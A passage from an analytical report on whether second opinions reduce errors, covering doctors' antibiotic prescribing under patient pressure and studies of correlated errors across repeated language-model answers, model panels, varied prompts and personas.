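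The veterans' ratings were also a less sensitive measure. Included Health patients gave one rating in the app immediately after the visit, while the veterans received an 18-item questionnaire by mail, often more than a year later. Some of its items concerned costs and access to care, which a prescription would hardly affect. Only a third of the veterans replied, and of the 67 who remembered leaving without an antibiotic, 35 had received one. Staub and colleagues found no sign that the delay changed the scores, but faulty memories could still hide a small effect of prescriptions on the ratings.

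Averages also mix patients who wanted an antibiotic with patients who did not. Cziner, Park and colleagues (2023) surveyed urgent-care patients in *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes* and found that a prescription affected adults' satisfaction only if they had thought beforehand that they might need one. The split was similar among the veterans, where those who expected an antibiotic but did not receive one scored 16.6 points lower than those who neither expected nor received one, although this comparison involved at most 32 people. A doctor who refuses therefore risks a poor rating mainly from patients who already believed they needed the drug, who are also the patients who most need a refusal when that belief is mistaken.

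### What doctors think patients want

Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013), in *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, studied 2,690 adults with a cough in 14 networks of primary care practices across Europe. They asked patients whether they had expected an antibiotic, and clinicians whether they thought the patient wanted one. Among patients with similar symptoms, the odds of a prescription were 2.08 times as high when the patient expected an antibiotic, and 12.18 times as high when the clinician believed the patient wanted one. If a clinician would otherwise prescribe to half of such patients, the first ratio raises that share to 68% and the second to 92%.

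The second ratio may overstate the influence of perceived wishes, because the same clinician recorded both the prescription and the impression of the patient, and someone who has decided to prescribe may come to believe that the patient wanted it. Even so, these doctors were not independent of the client (their γ, in the notation of the theory section, was above zero). The patients' views were not useful medical evidence either, because those who expected, hoped for or asked for an antibiotic were no sicker than the others and recovered at about the same speed, with or without the drug.

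Doctors were also poor at judging what their patients wanted. Clinicians thought that only 565 of the 1,211 patients who expected an antibiotic wanted one, and they thought the same of 253 of the 1,403 who did not expect one. The missed expectations provide some accidental protection, since a doctor cannot give way to hopes they have not noticed. An adviser with a written record of the patient's beliefs would have less need to guess.

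Doctors may even yield to pressure that does not exist. *The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior* (1999) found no link between what pediatricians prescribed and what parents actually expected. When the pediatricians thought a parent wanted an antibiotic, they diagnosed a bacterial infection 70% of the time, compared with 31% otherwise. Some of these children may have been sicker, which would worry parents and doctors alike. But if the wish to please affected a diagnosis, the parent could not have noticed, because the unneeded prescription would have come with a medical reason. Parents who did not get an antibiotic they expected were no less satisfied, but parents were less satisfied when the doctor did not communicate as they had expected.

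### Whether another doctor would have refused

Wide variation protects a patient only if a different doctor would have given the same patient a different answer. The best evidence comes from urgent-care centers, where patients rarely choose their clinician. *Association of a Clinician's Antibiotic-Prescribing Rate* (Shi, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) used insurance records from 232,256 visits to 736 US centers and divided the clinicians at each center into quarters by how often they prescribed antibiotics. Patients were similar in age, sex, income and region across the quarters. *A retrospective review of antibiotic use for acute respiratory infections* (Childers, Bisanz and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison at two clinics in San Diego.

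| Source | Who is compared | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | Individual telemedicine doctors | 19% | 90% |
| Shi and colleagues | Lowest and highest quarters of clinicians within urgent-care centers | 42% | 81% |
| Childers and colleagues | Lowest and highest quarters of clinicians at two urgent-care clinics | 22% | 54% |
| Coenen and colleagues | European practice networks | 18% | 88% |

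When two groups of clinicians see similar patients, the gap between their prescribing rates is the minimum rate at which they would disagree. In the centers that Shi and colleagues studied, high prescribers gave antibiotics to 81 of every 100 patients and low prescribers to 42, so at least 39 of the 100 would have received a prescription from a high prescriber but not from a low one. A patient given an antibiotic by a high prescriber would therefore have had at least a 48% chance of not getting one from a low prescriber. At the San Diego rates, that chance would be at least 60%.

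These estimates are probably somewhat high. The clinicians in the national study averaged only 24 visits each, so some landed in the top or bottom quarter by luck, which exaggerates the gaps between them. Many of the prescriptions were also justified. Shi and colleagues counted strep throat, sinusitis and ear infections, which may call for an antibiotic. But these diagnoses made up only about 32% of the low prescribers' visits, so at least 10 of every 100 of their patients got an antibiotic for an illness that does not usually need one, compared with at least 30 of every 100 among high prescribers.

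The records contain only one clinician's decision for each visit, so they can't show how often several doctors would all make the same mistake with one patient. The theory section's example of three advisers who all yield depended on this number. The gap between the quarters shows that doctors don't all behave the same way, but two lenient doctors might well give in in the same cases.

Nearby doctors also share habits. In the European study, 88% of patients in the Bratislava network received an antibiotic, compared with 18% in Barcelona, and differences in illness are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A patient in Bratislava who tried a second local doctor would probably have received the same answer. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) found that children were less likely to get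 antibiotics in video visits with primary care practitioners than with commercial telemedicine companies. This difference between types of provider is comparable to a difference between operators of an AI model.

Shared training can make doctors more alike in a way that helps patients. Kambam and colleagues report that the antibiotic rate for upper respiratory infections at Included Health was almost 75% below published rates for telemedicine, though they had no untrained group for comparison. *Evaluating an urgent care antibiotic stewardship intervention* reports a less certain result from a program in 49 urgent-care centers. Prescribing for viral infections and bronchitis fell from 18.0% to 13.6% of visits, but the change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the similarity of visits within a clinic. Where such training works, doctors vary less and patients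 are better protected, because more doctors refuse to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

The answer a patient gets also affects what they believe next time. Over the following year, high prescribers' patients filled 14.6% more antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections than low prescribers' patients, mainly because they went to a doctor more often. Their spouses also filled more. Shi and colleagues suggest that people credit the drug with a recovery that would have happened anyway, as the chatbot user did after last winter's cough. *Effects of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infection on future consultations* (Adamu, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a review of randomized trials, estimated that antibiotics raise later visits for similar illnesses by 10%, with a margin of error from a 1% fall to a 23% rise. Refusing antibiotics may therefore protect a patient beyond the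 current illness, and a lenient doctor helps create the expectations that the next doctor will face.

### Coming back, and choosing by stars

Patients who leave without an antibiotic can try again. In San Diego, 39.6% of those who did not get one at first and returned within two weeks got one at the second visit. Childers and colleagues do not say how many of them had asked for the drug the first time, and some may have become sicker in the meantime. The figure is only a little higher than the 35% for all visits, so the chance of getting an antibiotic on a return visit seems to have been much the same as on a first visit. At these rates, if every patient who went without came back once, about 61% would end up with an antibiotic, which is a smaller version of the redrawing problem. Repeat visits made up only 4.4% of the total, so most patients apparently accepted the first decision, though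 the records would not show whether they went to a clinic outside the system.

Choosing a doctor by ratings could undermine protection more, because it happens before the patient has heard any advice. In *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2021) studied ten years of patients' choices of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Moving from a low to a high online rating raised a surgeon's chance of being chosen by 22%, whereas a good official score for patient survival had no detectable effect. In a Mayo Clinic survey cited by *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction*, 75% of surgical patients said they would choose a physician based on ratings alone, and 88% said they would avoid one on that basis.

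At the telemedicine company that Martinez and colleagues studied, every doctor in the top quarter for patient satisfaction prescribed antibiotics at least half the time, according to Sax. A patient who accepted only those doctors would never meet the company's strictest ones. Competition may add to the effect. One Health Trust (2015), a research organization, found more antibiotic prescriptions in areas with more physician offices per person, though such areas may differ in other ways, and the pattern varied with local wealth.

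No single study followed patients from a star rating to an unneeded prescription, and heart patients may not choose doctors the way people with colds do. High ratings also don't always go to lenient doctors. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), a report from an infectious-disease research center, describes children's video visits in which pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 1.5 times their odds of a five-star rating. When a doctor prescribed no antibiotic, each additional six seconds of the visit raised those odds by 3%, perhaps because parents valued an explanation. A parent who chose one of these pediatricians by stars could still have been refused an antibiotic. But at the company in the 2018 study, few doctors who prescribed sparingly reached even the middle of the satisfaction ranking, so patients who chose by stars there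 would have lost much of the protection that differences among doctors offered.

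## Repeated-draw experiments: how much sampling changes the errors

A researcher can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and compare the errors, whereas medical records rarely show whether a second doctor would have repeated the first one's mistake. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers because researchers need them to identify which responses are wrong.

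### Hundreds of answers to each question

Fortuna and Bertalanič (November 2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Fermi problems ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Each model answered each problem about 350 times.

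The experiments measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and an answer a hundred times too low has an error of −2. Depending on the model, between 12% and 34% of single answers came within a factor of about three of the truth, and between 30% and 63% were off by a factor of more than 100.

Averaging thirty draws reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median model, compared with a single draw, and by no more than 5.4% in any model. If each model's draws had scattered evenly around the truth on every problem, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

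To find the reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into parts:

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here e_jk is the error of draw k on question j, and μ is the model's average error over all questions. The term c_j is how much further off the model is, on average, on question j, and u_jk is the chance error of the single draw. Every draw on a question contains the same μ and the same c_j. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B is the average variance of the chance errors, the error correlation between two draws is:

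$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

The median model had a ρ of 0.906. The formula for the effective number of opinions then gives 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), so thirty draws were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

### How draws can be independent and still err together

The draws were nevertheless independent in one sense. Fortuna and Bertalanič found practically no correlation (−0.010 to 0.032) between the chance errors of two draws on the same question. This does not contradict the 0.906, which measures something different.

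Suppose a model's answers cluster around a value 100 times too high on one problem and 100 times too low on another. If the first draw on a problem is about 100 times too high, the second will be too. A person seeking advice doesn't know how far off the model tends to be on their question, so they can learn a great deal about the next draw from the last one. If they already knew where the answers cluster, they would learn nothing about the next draw this way, since each draw lands a little above or below the center by chance. Averaging many draws would bring them very close to the center of the cluster, which is still wrong by a factor of 100.

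The 1.1 effective opinions and the error reduction of only 1.7% may seem inconsistent because the first is based on squared errors and the second on their absolute size (with errors above five orders of magnitude counted as five). If two draws are too high by 1.5 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, they miss by 2 on average, and their average also misses by 2. The mean squared error falls slightly, from 4.25 for the separate draws to 4 for their average. Averaging reduces the absolute size of the error only when some draws fall on each side of the truth, which was uncommon for these models.

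All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones, but this pattern accounted for only 17% of the variance of the shared error in the median model. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain much either, since removing the 5.5% of problems that looked doubtful changed the average errors by about 5%.

The balance between shared and chance error also depends on the task. On 500 problems from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, ρ was 0.887 and thirty draws reduced the error by 1.0%. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, ρ was 0.763. The error fell by 21.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but by only 2.1% for the median model. Repeated sampling can therefore be useful when a model's answers scatter widely around a fairly accurate center.

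All the draws for a question started from the same kind of prompt, with no information about who was asking. The shared error in this experiment is therefore the part that every user would encounter. The γ term from the theory section was absent.

### Higher temperatures and group discussion

Fortuna and Bertalanič tried to make the draws less alike by sampling more randomly, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models. The typical spread among ten draws more than quadrupled, from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the error of their average changed by about 1% at most. The variance of the shared error fell by 3% to 4%, while the variance of the chance error rose by a similar amount.

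A user who asked ten times at the higher temperature would have seen a wider range of answers, centered on nearly the same wrong value. The extra variety could mislead them, because it looks like disagreement among people who thought about the problem independently.

Discussion reduced variety instead, and its effect on accuracy was equally small. When a model was shown its other answers and revised each of five draws over two rounds, the spread fell by 93%. For most models, at least three of the five draws ended with the same number on at least half of the problems. The shared error did not change. In a second set of runs, revising each answer without showing the model any others produced at least as large a gain on these problems, so the agreement after discussion was not evidence of better answers.

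### Repeated yes-or-no judgments

Fermi problems exaggerate how far off a model can be, and advice is often a yes or a no. Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether proposed answers to reasoning problems were correct. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers compared the 52,500 judgments with human labels.

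On the part of the test where half of the proposed answers were correct, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More judgments would have added little. For the model with the highest correlation under the standard prompt, twenty judgments would have been worth 1.123 independent ones, compared with 1.116 for ten. The correlation was not clearly related to model size. It was sometimes lower on the harder part of the test, but even there no number of judgments could have been worth more than 3.13 independent ones.

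The invented model in the theory section, which nearly always yielded in some cases and almost never in others, had a ρ of 0.90, so real models can be about as uneven. Zhang and Martinez describe the pattern with a similar statistical model, in which each case has its own probability of a wrong judgment. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 15% of bad answers, and a user whose first draw was wrong asks two more times. If the draws were independent, both repeats would also be wrong about 2% of the time. In their statistical model, both are wrong 41% of the time if ρ is 0.5 and 87% of the time if ρ is 0.9.

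They also simulated majority votes for a model that is correct about 86% of the time on a single try. Ten independent judgments produced a correct majority 99.6% of the time. With a ρ of 0.5 the figure was 88.5%, and with a ρ of 0.9 it was 86.5%, hardly better than asking once.

The models' own difficulty ratings would do little to help users identify the questions on which asking again is useless. Under one of the prompts, the models rated the difficulty of each case from 1 to 5. These ratings were only weakly related to the actual errors, and for most models they explained less than 15% of the extra variation between cases.

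### Asking a different model

Another way to check a model's answer is to ask a different model. In the Fermi experiment, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two draws from the same model. Thirty answers with the lower correlation would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, about 0.5 more than thirty draws from one model.

This difference mattered a little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average error of teams drawn from each of the five alone. However, the mixed team was no better than a team drawn from the best of the five, and none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than the most accurate single model. On average, the models also tended to err on the high side, so combining them did not cancel these errors.

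Other researchers have measured the same thing with panels of AI judges, which label texts or compare answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong.

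Changing how the models answered did not make them more independent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the panel worth 2.17 votes, and having the models reason step by step before answering reduced it to 1.94. Which companies had made the models also mattered little. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

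Using the same model twice makes a bigger difference. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had seven models check facts about products against their descriptions, each under three differently written prompts. The correlation between one model and itself under different prompts, which they call "within a family", was 0.53, compared with 0.34 between different models. All 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was right 95.2% of the time, against 92.1% for the best single combination. A panel can therefore be useful even when it is equivalent to few independent votes. These accuracies may be somewhat too high, because the researchers accepted most of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with them.

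The strongest models may be more alike than weaker ones. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues found to be worth 3.51 independent ones were all small open-weight models. The same study also tested three leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

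The correlation among the leading models' errors stayed almost the same when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the weaker judges' errors. The correlation therefore doesn't seem to arise because accurate models make their few errors on the hardest questions, and its cause remains unknown. The errors of leading and weaker models had an average correlation of only 0.07, and a panel of both was worth 3.83 independent judges. But the weaker models, which supplied most of the independent opinions, were wrong more often, and the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models.

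### What is lost when everyone uses one model

The table compares these correlations. It gives 1/ρ, the ceiling on the effective number of opinions, instead of each panel's effective number, because the experiments used different numbers of answers. The tasks and ways of measuring error also differ, so comparisons within a task are more reliable than comparisons between tasks.

| Answers compared | Task | Error correlation ρ | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
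|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from one model | Fermi problems | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Answers from different models | Fermi problems | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Draws from one model | Checking proposed answers | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–2.0 |
| One model under three prompts | Product descriptions | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Answers from different models | Product descriptions | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Ten judges from five small models | Comparing answers | 0.21 | 4.9 |
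| Three leading models | Comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Nine models | Language inference, three datasets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.6–3.0 |
| Human annotators | Language inference, three datasets | 0.08–0.16 | 6–12 |

The last row comes from Kohli's estimate that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies the correlations shown. The estimate probably favors people, because the correct label was the annotators' majority view. Doctors who studied from the same textbooks may also be less independent than people recruited to label sentences.

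With these reservations, the loss from relying on one model seems real but modest. On both tasks that allow a direct comparison, replacing several models with one lowers the ceiling by about one opinion or less. The gap between any group of models and a group of people looks much larger. Switching between rival chatbots recovers some of what a single model lacks, but much less than the number of chatbots suggests.

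The same problem appears with legal questions, a more practical setting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Questions that only one model missed could inflate this figure, because a single wrong answer counts as 100% agreement. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

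A client who listened for objections instead of counting votes would usually have come across the correct answer when the best model was wrong, but would have had difficulty recognizing it. On all but five of the 305 questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right option. The best model missed 29 questions, and on 24 of those at least one of the other 14 was right. But some models were right and others wrong on 205 questions, so the client would have heard disagreement on about two-thirds of them all, usually when the best model was right.

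### Open-ended answers

Many requests for advice have no single correct answer, so researchers can measure only how similar the answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and drew 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be close for texts with similar meanings, and computed a similarity score for each pair. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

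At a temperature of 1.0, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river. A plot of the answers seemed to show only one other large group, which compared time to a weaver.

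Another test used a temperature of 2.0 and min-p, a sampling rule meant to keep very random text coherent. Still, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed how much these numbers prove, mainly because of the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of randomly paired answers, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Those pairs usually answered different requests, so they had no subject in common. Two people describing a phone case would also write more similar texts than one person describing a phone case and another inventing a religion.

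Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often. Some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

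They also examined the metaphors in their own set of 750 answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many less common images made up the rest. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. More importantly, neither study has human answers for comparison. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

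In the new set of answers, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the other team's original result. Together, the studies show that asking a model again usually produces a similar answer and that rival models often give similar answers too, but they don't show that models are less varied than people.

The second dispute is about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original paper as concluding that diversity needs solutions in training, because min-p had failed to restore it. They reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is not evidence against other methods, such as changing the prompt. One version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues is more cautious. It treats sampling methods and training as complementary, and describes the random pairs as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

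To test prompting, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best, more than tripling one measure of how many directions the embeddings varied in. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers also fell, from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be due to chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. Prompting clearly made the texts more varied, but there is weaker evidence that it made the ideas more varied.

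Similar answers do no harm when they are right. A patient who asks five times whether a cold needs an antibiotic should hear "no" each time. When the usual answer is wrong, the rare answers become important, and the metaphors suggest they may be unevenly distributed across models. Most of the unusual metaphors came from five of the 15 models, which often responded with a list of several. Someone using one of the other ten would have seen few of them, however often they asked.

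### Medical questions and newer models

The models in the Fermi experiment had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. Today's leading models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may recur just as reliably.

*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) provides some evidence from medicine. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions about patients' records five times. The study's tasks included predicting which unit a hospital patient would move to next and whether a patient in intensive care would die within 24 hours. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the runs, was between 0.865 and 0.907. Alpha is 1 if each question gets the same score in every run and about 0 if scores on the same question are no more alike than scores on different questions, so it behaves much like ρ. If alpha is treated as ρ, the five runs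 were worth about 1.1 independent attempts, almost the same as for the much smaller models that answered Fermi problems.

The earlier medical studies of repeatability discussed in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) each scored a single output, such as an examination answer, a summary of a note or a decision about how urgently an emergency patient needs care. In a real consultation the patient can object, and a model that gives the same correct answer every time in an examination might change that answer when a patient objects.

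*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the advice that people receive. Models and physicians rated preventive care for two patients, each in a longer and a shorter visit. Across the four scenarios, the median standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models and between 0.77 and 1.39 for the physicians. The physicians varied most when time was short, which suggests that some of their differences came from haste rather than considered disagreement. A second opinion from a physician would probably have been more likely to differ than one from a model, though it would not always have been better advice.

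## Prompt experiments: whether different instructions produce different judgement

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether image and text classifiers built on one shared model fail the same people. The results were mixed, and the overlap in failures depended on how developers had adapted the model.

Those tests adapted the model by training it further or by training a new classifier on top of it. A system prompt changes only the input, so two operators with different prompts could get different errors from the same deployed model, or the same errors in a different tone.

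### Four strategies for the same problems

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested the effect of different prompts in a mathematics competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to make up to eight attempts at each problem, at a temperature of 1.0, and chose the answer by a weighted vote. In the standard version, every attempt had the same system prompt, which asked for step-by-step work. In the mixed versions, some attempts had other instructions: to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem and apply the usual techniques.

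| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight standard | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one by type | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity made performance worse, but the scores were 40, 40 and 38, and Nitarach ran each mixture only once. Luck could easily explain differences this small. The standard version's scores ranged from 34 to 42, and another prompt, which had the model write code first, scored 41 on its first run and then 38 and 34. The scores do show that mixing strategies made no large difference, whereas switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average to 31.

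Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, which left nothing for varied prompts to improve. The evidence is a set of 19 estimates of the error correlation, all of them negative. For a problem with v correct answers in N attempts, Nitarach set p equal to v/N and calculated:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

However, this formula gives a negative number whatever the model does. Since v/N is p, one can take p out of both terms of the numerator:

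$$p\left[\frac{v-1}{N-1}-\frac{v}{N}\right]=p\cdot\frac{v-N}{N(N-1)}=-\frac{p(1-p)}{N-1}$$

Dividing by p(1 − p) then leaves:

$$\hat\rho=-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The estimate depends on the number of attempts but not on how many were correct. It is −0.143 for every problem with eight attempts and −0.5 for every problem with three. All 19 published values fit this pattern, so they cannot show whether the errors were independent.

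It is a mistake to compare attempts only with other attempts at the same problem, because shared error shows up only in a comparison across problems. If four of eight answers are correct and one sets a correct answer aside, only three of the other seven are correct, which makes the answers look negatively correlated. Nitarach also had to leave out the problems on which the attempts agree most, those where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because the formula would divide by zero.

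Suppose a model solves half of the problems on all eight attempts and the other half on four of eight. Its overall accuracy is 0.75. Using 0.75 for p and averaging the first term of the numerator over all the problems gives a correlation of 0.24. Nitarach's method would discard the problems the model always solved and report −0.143 for each of the others.

Measurements on other reasoning tasks also make it likely that errors in the competition were correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 among repeated draws from one model, 0.52 among models from the same family and 0.47 among models from different families. The new strategies may not have changed which problems were hard for the model. They may also have lowered accuracy somewhat, since the three alternatives scored 37, 39 and 36 when used for all eight attempts.

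### Giving each prompt something different to check

Varied prompts have worked better when each one directs the model to a different part of the task. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models had to judge whether proofs were correct. A panel of 12 prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness, did better than 12 uses of the best single prompt, even though the repeated prompt had the advantage of a voting threshold chosen after the results were known. One of the two models was gpt-oss-120b, which Nitarach also used, so instructions can change that model's errors on at least some tasks.

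Merging the 12 prompts into one long prompt worked little better than a basic prompt. The model apparently had to make the checks separately. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) describes a related method for yes-or-no questions, in which one model answers several interpretations of the same question and the majority answer is used. This improved accuracy, often by more than a vote among different models did.

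An operator's instructions could have a similar effect on advice. A pharmacy that tells the model to check for drug interactions in every request might catch a danger that a general chatbot misses. But the gains in these experiments came from combining many answers, and a pharmacy customer normally gets only one.

### Different characters, similar answers

An operator can also give the model a character, such as a cautious nurse or a blunt coach. If each character came with its own judgment, products built on one model might differ as much as the doctors in a town do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how varied such characters are. The researchers wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. They had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the answers with those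 of 2,058 people in the United States.

Each set of answers corresponds to a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one for each item. Xiao and colleagues call it persona collapse when the points bunch together even though the descriptions differ. They measure it in three ways.

Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach. The researchers drew a sphere around each person's point, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbors, and counted the spheres that contained at least one persona.

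Uniformity measures whether the personas spread out or form clumps. The researchers picked random locations in the region the personas occupy and measured the distance u from each location to the nearest persona. They also measured the distance w from each of an equal number of personas to its nearest neighbor, and calculated:

$$H=\frac{\sum u}{\sum u+\sum w}$$

For points scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and H is about 0.5. When the points form tight clumps, w is small and H approaches 1.

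Complexity estimates how many independent directions the points vary in locally. Personas that all lay along a curved line could fall inside many of the human spheres and score well on coverage, but their complexity would be close to 1.

| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
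| The same, after training on literary characters (CoSER-Llama-8B) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Similar model after persona training (CoSER-Qwen-32B) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Similar model after persona training and reinforcement learning (HER-32B) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to the human figures on all three measures. One measure is not enough, because MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied in many directions but were mostly unlike those of real people. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed well below the human level.

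Further training to play characters reduced coverage in both model families. After this training, the Llama model chose the middle option, "3", in 83.7% of its answers. In the Qwen family, reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) made the answers more complex but moved them further from the human range.

These personas did not describe the people in the comparison group, and their profiles set personality traits to levels such as low or high, which may have encouraged the answers to clump. Qwen3-32B's answers also clumped when the researchers gave it profiles of the actual respondents, so the invented personas are unlikely to fully explain the clumping. The study did not include the leading proprietary models.

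Varied answers to a personality questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how varied a model's advice will be. The Llama model trained on literary characters had the least varied personalities among the role-play models that followed their personas well, yet its answers to 131 moral scenarios were the most varied of all. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but it gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the moral scenarios.

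### Prompts that widen the range of opinions

Personas can still make a model's answers more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users, extracted the opinions from each answer and measured how far apart they were. Most of the gain came from one sentence giving the persona an occupation, such as elementary school teacher. Adding a name, age, race and location did not reliably help, and in some models it reduced the variety. Even a biography of about 150 words increased the average distance between opinions by only 13.6% compared with no persona.

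Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Changing the form of the conversation had a larger one. Yao compared interviews, in which each persona answered two neutral follow-up questions, with discussions among five personas. On average, 79% of the groups of similar opinions found in one format had no close match in the other. The figure was about 30% between two random halves of answers collected in the same way, so roughly half of the opinion groups were specific to one format. Follow-up questions widened the range of answers even without a persona, which suggests that a user might hear more by asking what else there is to consider than by regenerating the answer.

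*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sought personas as different from one another as possible by having a language model repeatedly rewrite existing ones and keeping those that were far from the others. When a model suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, its answers were 78.8% more spread out with these personas than without any. On open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the Artificial Hivemind dispute, the average similarity of answers fell from 0.946 to 0.798. Randomly chosen personas alone lowered it to 0.864, so more than half of the drop did not depend on careful selection.

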